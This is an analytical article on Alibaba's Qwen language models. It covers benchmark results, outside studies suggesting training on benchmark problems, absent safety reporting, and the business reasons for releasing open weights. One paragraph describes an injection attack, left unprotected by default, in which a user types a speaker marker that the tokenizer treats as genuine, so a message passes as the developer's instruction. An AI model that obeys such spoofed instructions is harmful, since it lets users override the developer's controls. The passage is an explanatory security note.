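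Yi-34B was a closer rival to Qwen-72B than Llama 2 was. It scored within two points of Qwen-72B on MMLU, C-Eval, CMMLU and BBH and needed about half the memory. On these figures, a business that mainly wanted broad knowledge in Chinese and English had little reason to pay for the larger model. Qwen-72B had a clearer advantage in mathematics and programming.

Qwen-72B-Chat also beat Llama 2 70B's chat model, by 75.0 to 63.8 on MMLU and 64.6 to 32.3 on HumanEval, according to Alibaba Cloud. Fan reported that Qwen-72B outperformed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "in many tasks". On the four main benchmarks on the chat model's card, however, Qwen-72B-Chat beat GPT-4 only on C-Eval. GPT-4 led by 83.0 to 75.0 on MMLU, 86.6 to 64.6 on HumanEval and 91.4 to 76.4 on GSM8K.

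### Similar size, but more training

Qwen-72B and Llama 2 70B are almost the same size, but Alibaba trained its model on over 3 trillion tokens and Meta used 2 trillion. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter per token. About two of the six go into predicting the token, and four into working out how to adjust the parameters. This gives

- Qwen-72B: 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations
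- Llama 2 70B: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations

Alibaba therefore used about 50% more computation, nearly all of it because of the extra text. The comparison is still reasonable for someone choosing a model to run, because the running cost depends mostly on the model's size. It is weaker evidence on whether Alibaba had better methods than Meta, because Meta could also have improved its model by training it for longer.

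The choice of training data must have mattered as well as the amount of computation. By the same formula, Qwen-14B took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations to train, less than a third of Llama 2 70B's total, yet it beat that model on C-Eval, MATH and HumanEval. Alibaba may have used more Chinese, mathematics and code, or its data may have contained the test problems or very similar ones.

### Were the test problems in the training data?

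Two outside teams looked for signs of contamination in Qwen models, and both used GSM8K. This benchmark has a training set, which developers may train models on, and a separate test set for measuring the result. A model trained on the training set has an advantage over one that wasn't, but only a model trained on the test set has seen the test questions in advance.

The first test is in *Skywork* (2023), the technical report on the Chinese-English model Skywork-13B. The Skywork team measured how well 14 models predicted the text of three sets of problems with their answers: the training set, the test set and new problems that GPT-4 wrote in the same style. They reported the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better. A model that had seen none of the problems should have about the same loss on all three sets.

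| Model | Training set | Test set | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 |

Llama 2 13B had about the same perplexity (the effective number of equally likely next tokens) on all three sets. Qwen-14B had the largest gap between training and test problems of any model tested, with perplexities of about 1.5 and 2.8, and Qwen-7B had the second largest. The Skywork team concluded that several models, including both Qwens, had probably trained heavily on the GSM8K training set or similar data.

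The evidence that Qwen saw the test set is much weaker. Aquila2-34B, whose developers had accidentally trained it on the GSM8K test set, had a loss 0.51 lower on the test problems than on the new ones. The difference was 0.11 for Qwen-14B and only 0.03 for Qwen-7B. Training only on the training set could produce differences this small, since the training and test problems came from the same project and GPT-4, which wrote the new ones, may write slightly differently.

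This kind of training can raise scores a great deal even without the test questions. In another experiment, the Skywork team trained an early version of their own model on 1 billion tokens of science and mathematics material resembling the benchmarks. Its GSM8K score rose from 6.9 to 40.7 and its C-Eval score from 28.3 to 50.8, while its predictions of ordinary web text got worse. Alibaba trained Qwen-14B on 3,000 times as many tokens. The Skywork team were competitors of Alibaba, but they also published their own model's losses, which differed by just 0.04 between the training and test sets.

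In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a different method on 31 models and added the harder MATH benchmark. They had ChatGPT reword every problem three times and compared how well each model predicted the original and reworded versions. A model that does much better on the original wording has probably seen it. They then subtracted the test-set result from the training-set result, which cancels out most of the effect of ChatGPT's writing style. To check the method, they trained another model, Mistral-7B, on 1,000 benchmark problems, and the expected gap appeared.

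The Qwen models scored near the top on this measure, along with Aquila2 and InternLM-2, while the Llama models scored close to zero. One of the four researchers also belonged to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops InternLM, so the study's unfavorable findings included the laboratory's own model.

Xu and colleagues also looked for individual problems that a model had memorised. They cut each problem off at five random points and checked whether the model predicted the next five tokens exactly at every point. Qwen-1.8B did so for 223 problems from the GSM8K training set, 67 from the MATH training set and 25 from the MATH test set. Small models usually memorise less than large ones, so Qwen-1.8B had probably seen many of these problems repeatedly.

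The 25 test problems are the most serious finding, though they could not have changed the MATH score by much. The team sampled up to 3,000 problems from each set, so 25 is a little under 1%. The true number could be higher, because this check misses reworded or reformatted problems. The broader comparison also fails if a model has seen the training and test sets equally often, because the two effects cancel out.

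These results fit Alibaba's description of its 13-token filter. According to that description, the filter checked only instruction data, and only against test sets, so it would have let through benchmark training sets and any MATH test problems on ordinary web pages. Including benchmark training sets in a model's training data was not unusual, and OpenAI disclosed that it had done so for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues consider the practice acceptable if developers document it, but Alibaba did not do so for specific benchmarks.

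Qwen-72B's GSM8K and MATH scores deserve the same suspicion as those of the smaller models, because Alibaba describes its training data in much the same terms. This is an inference, since the *Skywork* test came out a month before Qwen-72B, and Xu and colleagues counted the problems that Qwen-1.8B had memorised. Qwen-72B's lead over Llama 2 70B in mathematics probably reflects both real ability and training on very similar problems, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

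There is better evidence for the lead in Chinese, from a test in which memorising exam questions would not help. The Skywork team also collected Chinese web pages on subjects such as technology, films and finance, all published after September 1, 2023, so most of the models could not have seen them in training. Qwen-14B had an average perplexity of 9.67 on these pages, second only to Skywork-13B's 9.42 among 13 models. Llama 2 13B came last with 23.54.

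### Safety tests

Alibaba Cloud reported no safety results on the card for Qwen-72B-Chat, and had reported none for Qwen-14B-Chat. It could have used *SafetyBench* (2023), a suitable test that was already public, to compare its chat models with Meta's in both Chinese and English. The benchmark has 11,435 multiple-choice questions on seven kinds of safety problem. These questions test whether a model can recognise a safe answer, which does not guarantee that it will refuse a harmful request, though *SafetyBench* reports that the two abilities are correlated.

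The sample code on the card also includes a warning that protection against "injection attacks" is off by default. Unless a developer turns it on, the tokenizer can treat a speaker marker that a user types as a real one, so the user could pass off a message as an instruction from the chatbot's developer.

### How developers received the models

Alibaba Cloud said that Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B, the image model Qwen-VL and their chat versions had been downloaded more than 1.5 million times from ModelScope and Hugging Face between August and early December. The count did not include the new Qwen-72B and Qwen-1.8B. It shows considerable interest but doesn't measure how many people used Qwen, since one developer or automated system can download the same model many times.

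Press coverage mostly repeated Alibaba's scores. McKay, for example, reported that Qwen-72B beat Llama 2 70B on every task and GPT-3.5 on seven of ten, without mentioning that the figures came from Alibaba. Alibaba did publish its evaluation scripts, so anyone with enough hardware could rerun the tests. Rerunning them would reveal a miscalculated score, but a model trained on the test questions would get the same inflated score again.

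Hugging Face's standard software could not run the 2023 models by itself, so users had to load them with the "trust_remote_code" setting, which lets Python files from the model's page run on the user's computer. A business with strict security rules would have to inspect those files first, and again whenever Alibaba changed them. The model card for Qwen1.5-72B lists no longer needing the setting among the improvements over the 2023 models.

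## Why Alibaba chose open weights, and what followed

In 2023, Alibaba told developers and the press that it was giving away Qwen models to help smaller companies use AI, while its chief executive told investors that doing so would help Alibaba rent out computing power.

### What Alibaba said at the time

When Alibaba released Qwen-7B, it said that China had fewer good open models than the West and that Tongyi Qianwen would give developers more choice, according to TMTPost's *Alibaba Open-Sources its Seven-Billion-Parameter AI Model Similar to Meta’s Llama 2* (2023).

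In an interview that Alibaba Cloud published that autumn, its chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren, repeated the company's August message about helping smaller businesses. When Qwen-72B came out, he tied the releases to the company's main business. Alibaba Cloud quoted him as saying, "We aspire to become the most open cloud."

On an earnings call about a week after the release of Qwen-7B, Daniel Zhang, then Alibaba's chairman and chief executive, was asked how the company would make money from AI. He said the best way was to have all AI companies and all models use Alibaba's cloud, as Li reported in *Alibaba Cloud Vows to Bet on AI Revolution* (2023). He also promised to stick to the open-source strategy.

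The cloud business needed new customers. According to Li's figures, it had brought in 25.1 billion yuan between April and June, only 3% more than a year earlier. Demand for remote work and online teaching had fallen since the pandemic, and a large customer was buying less.

### From free weights to rented computing

Zhang did not explain exactly how free weights would bring in cloud revenue, but the argument probably goes like this:

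1. Alibaba has already paid to train the model, so each extra download costs it very little.
2. Developers can try the model without a contract or a budget, so more of them learn to use it and build products on it.
3. Those products need computing, first to fine-tune the model and then to answer every request from a user.
4. Some of the developers rent that computing from Alibaba.
5. The rent comes to more than Alibaba could have earned by charging for the model.

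ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, made the fourth step easier. Developers could test a model there for free, fine-tune it and run it on Alibaba Cloud. By the site's first anniversary in late 2023, it had more than 2,300 models and 2.8 million active developers, according to Alibaba Cloud. The company also held a hackathon that autumn, and the prizes included free cloud computing.

The fourth step is still the weakest, because the 2023 licence did not require anyone to use Alibaba's cloud. In the same interview, Zhou said developers could run ModelScope's models on other cloud platforms or on their own machines. Amazon or Microsoft could therefore rent out computers to run Qwen, and Alibaba would earn nothing. A business that already owned a good graphics card could run Qwen-7B without renting anything.

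Alibaba was also short of computing capacity to rent out. Zhang said on the August call that global supply constraints had let the company meet only part of the demand for model training and related services. More developers would have brought in little extra revenue until Alibaba had more chips, so the free weights make more sense as a long-term investment in future customers than as a way to rent out idle machines.

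US export controls had restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022, which made it harder for Alibaba to expand. The chip shortage could have been a reason to publish Qwen, since people who run the models on their own hardware do not use Alibaba's, but neither Zhang nor Zhou gave this as a motive. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later reported that open models had helped China overcome its limited computing power. That finding concerns the effect of many companies' releases and is weak evidence of why Alibaba published Qwen.

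Zhang's argument also does not depend on Qwen, since a customer who runs Llama 2 on Alibaba's cloud pays for computing just as a Qwen user does. His plan therefore explains ModelScope, which hosts models from many developers, better than it explains Alibaba's decision to publish its own models. But having its own open model gave Alibaba something to offer customers who wanted a model that was good at Chinese, and some of them might later pay for the larger versions that it kept closed.

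### Pressure from open and closed rivals

Alibaba was publishing models before the ChatGPT boom. In November 2022 it opened ModelScope with nearly 400 models that its research institute, DAMO Academy, had developed over five years. The model count comes from Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, a translation of an April 2025 interview with Zhou by the Chinese outlet LatePost. But when Alibaba announced Tongyi Qianwen, a commercial model, five months after opening ModelScope, it kept the model closed.

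Competition increased between April and August, when Baichuan and Meta released open models. A developer who could use one of these for free had less reason to pay for a small closed model from Alibaba.

Part of Alibaba's licence follows Meta's Llama 2 licence almost word for word, so Alibaba clearly had Llama 2 in mind by the time it wrote the licence. This doesn't show that Llama 2 caused the release. Zhou had already spoken in favour of open models at a company event in June, according to TMTPost, although supporting open models in general is different from releasing Alibaba's own.

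Another possible motive was to catch up with closed rivals. A company that is behind gives up less by publishing its model than the leader would, because it can't charge as much for it. It may also gain users and outside improvements that it could not have bought. TMTPost saw this motive in Meta, which was trying to catch OpenAI and Google. In 2025, LatePost asked Zhou about a remark by his former Microsoft colleague Harry Shum that the company in first place stays closed and the one in second place opens up. Zhou replied that open-source programs such as Spark and Flink had become the standard for processing large amounts of data. His examples suggest that openness can succeed, but they don't rule out Shum's explanation.

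Baidu, the search company behind the chatbot Ernie Bot, took the opposite view. Its founder, Robin Li, argued in April 2024 that open models would fall further behind closed ones, but Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. This reversal suggests that keeping models closed became difficult for a Chinese developer once strong free models were available, though it does not show that publishing weights is profitable.

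### Zhou's account in 2025

LatePost described Zhou as the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models, and his interview is the most detailed account of how the company made the choice. His first reason was that models would become a basic input for businesses, and publishing them would help them spread. His second was that open source had become an important source of innovation, because outside developers improve the models and companies that try them for free send back feedback.

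When LatePost asked what worries Alibaba's senior managers had raised about losing sales of closed models, Zhou said there had been no heated discussions. He considered staying closed the greater risk, because open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often develops faster. He gave as examples Spark and Android, Google's open-source phone operating system.

The interview came out with the Qwen3 models, when developers had already made more than 100,000 models from Qwen, more than from Llama. Zhou may therefore have remembered the decision as more obvious than it was. LatePost wrote that publishing large models had not been an easy choice in 2022 and 2023. Zhou also presented ModelScope and the release of Qwen as parts of one plan, which leaves out the months when Tongyi Qianwen was only available as a closed model.

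Zhou's comments on the cloud are more convincing evidence of the original motive because they agree with what Zhang told investors in 2023. Zhou said cloud computing and models had equal priority and could not be separated. He also said Alibaba Cloud had supported DeepSeek, a competing Chinese developer, from the beginning because a cloud company should let customers choose their model.

*Alibaba's Open-Source AI Journey* (2025), published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, gives different reasons: wider access to AI, scientific research, collaboration and transparency. It does not list cloud revenue. The article also says that open source lets researchers inspect a model's training data, but they could not do this with the 2023 Qwen models.

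### Looser licences, then tighter ones

Alibaba kept publishing weights after 2023, usually on more generous terms, but it also kept many of its best models closed.

| Generation | Date | Licence for the published weights | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 | June and September 2024 | Apache 2.0 for most sizes, Alibaba's own licences for the rest | Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025) |
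| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 for all eight original models | Qwen3-Max (September 2025) |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
| Qwen3.7 | May and June 2026 | No weights published | Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus |
| Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 for the 27-billion-parameter model, Alibaba's own licences for the flagship and Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-Flash |
| Qwen4 | November 2026 | None yet | Qwen4-Max |

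The Apache licence does not limit the number of users or forbid training other models on the output. Alibaba gave up most of its legal control over how people used the models by choosing this licence. This fits the idea that it cared more about adoption than licence fees.

Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, left in March 2026, soon after the Qwen3.5 release. Some observers feared that Alibaba would turn away from open models, but the company said it would continue. It published Qwen3.6 weights in April, kept both Qwen3.7 models closed, and published its largest open model yet in August.

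That model, the open version of Qwen3.8-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights alone take up 4.8 terabytes, enough to fill sixty 80-gigabyte graphics cards. Hardly any developer owns that much hardware, so most users have to go through a company that hosts the model.

The third step of the cloud argument is much stronger here than it was for Qwen-7B, because nearly every user needs to rent computing. Rival cloud companies are also a bigger threat, since they can compete for nearly all of that business. The licence therefore requires model providers with more than $50 million in revenue over 12 months to obtain a commercial licence from Alibaba. The company also left image input and the option to answer without a long reasoning step out of the open version, which gave customers who wanted these features a reason to use Alibaba's hosted version.

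Competition may again have influenced the decision. A few days after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released a competing model, Kimi K3, Alibaba announced that it would publish the flagship's weights.

Alibaba launched the next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on November 16, 2026, and had not published its weights by early December. Developers use it through Alibaba's cloud and pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Stan contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the first model in the Max line with published weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers. The post adds that Alibaba plans to open smaller Qwen4 models.

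By keeping Qwen4-Max closed, Alibaba is therefore returning to its usual practice. In August 2023, it also gave away a small model and kept larger ones on its own servers. Zhou's claim that staying closed is the greater risk evidently does not apply to every model, since Alibaba still prefers to sell access to most of its strongest ones.

### Did the users become cloud customers?

The first part of the 2023 argument, that free weights would attract developers, has held up well. Qwen's downloads rose from 1.5 million in the last months of 2023 to a total of 300 million by April 2025. Rai reported for Bloomberg in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) that by August 2026, Alibaba's open models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Google's models had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million, according to Hugging Face. The periods don't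 match exactly, but Alibaba's lead is too large for that to explain it.

Alibaba's cloud revenue also grew 53% year on year to 61.0 billion yuan between July and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). Sales to outside customers rose 64%, which Alibaba attributed largely to growing use of its AI products, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*.

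AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in revenue that quarter, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (Cheng, 2026). It was the thirteenth quarter in a row in which this revenue at least doubled from a year earlier. Counting back puts the start of the run in the July to September quarter of 2023, when Alibaba released Qwen-7B.

The timing is only weak evidence that open weights caused the growth. Alibaba opened its hosted chatbot to the public in the same quarter, and demand for AI was rising worldwide. The figures also don't distinguish customers who came for Alibaba's open models from those who wanted its closed models, another company's model or more computing. The growth has also been expensive. The cloud division is profitable, but Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% and its free cash flow fell further below zero, according to EconoTimes.

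Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen but is not Alibaba's customer. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the model "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Airbnb uses customised versions for an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and for summarising about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. It runs them on a provider's computers in the United States and has not paid any Chinese developer. These details come from a congressional investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

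The argument may be stronger where Alibaba's cloud is a more natural choice. Rai wrote that the company distributes Qwen through its cloud to business customers in markets including Southeast Asia and Africa, but gave no revenue figures for those markets.

It is also unclear how loyal Qwen's users are. LatePost asked Zhou about reports that more than 20% of Qwen developers had switched to DeepSeek after the release of its R1 model in January 2025. Zhou said Alibaba had not seen significant migration. The food-delivery company DoorDash, which has used 25 families of Chinese models, told the congressional investigators that it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that one, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months.

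The Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of that investigation on November 20, 2026. They see the spread of Chinese open models as a state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. In the foreword, they cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also say Chinese developers receive state investment and subsidised computing.

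State support may well have helped Alibaba's models spread, but this does not show that the government told the company to publish Qwen in 2023. Alibaba had its own commercial reasons, and Zhang had explained the main one to investors. The chairs also warn that new licences make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements. The first Qwen licence had already required the largest commercial users to ask for permission.

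The chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and building an American alternative, as Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Such a ban would make it harder for Alibaba to turn its American users into paying customers, though the company would lose little immediate revenue from users like Airbnb, which pay it nothing now.
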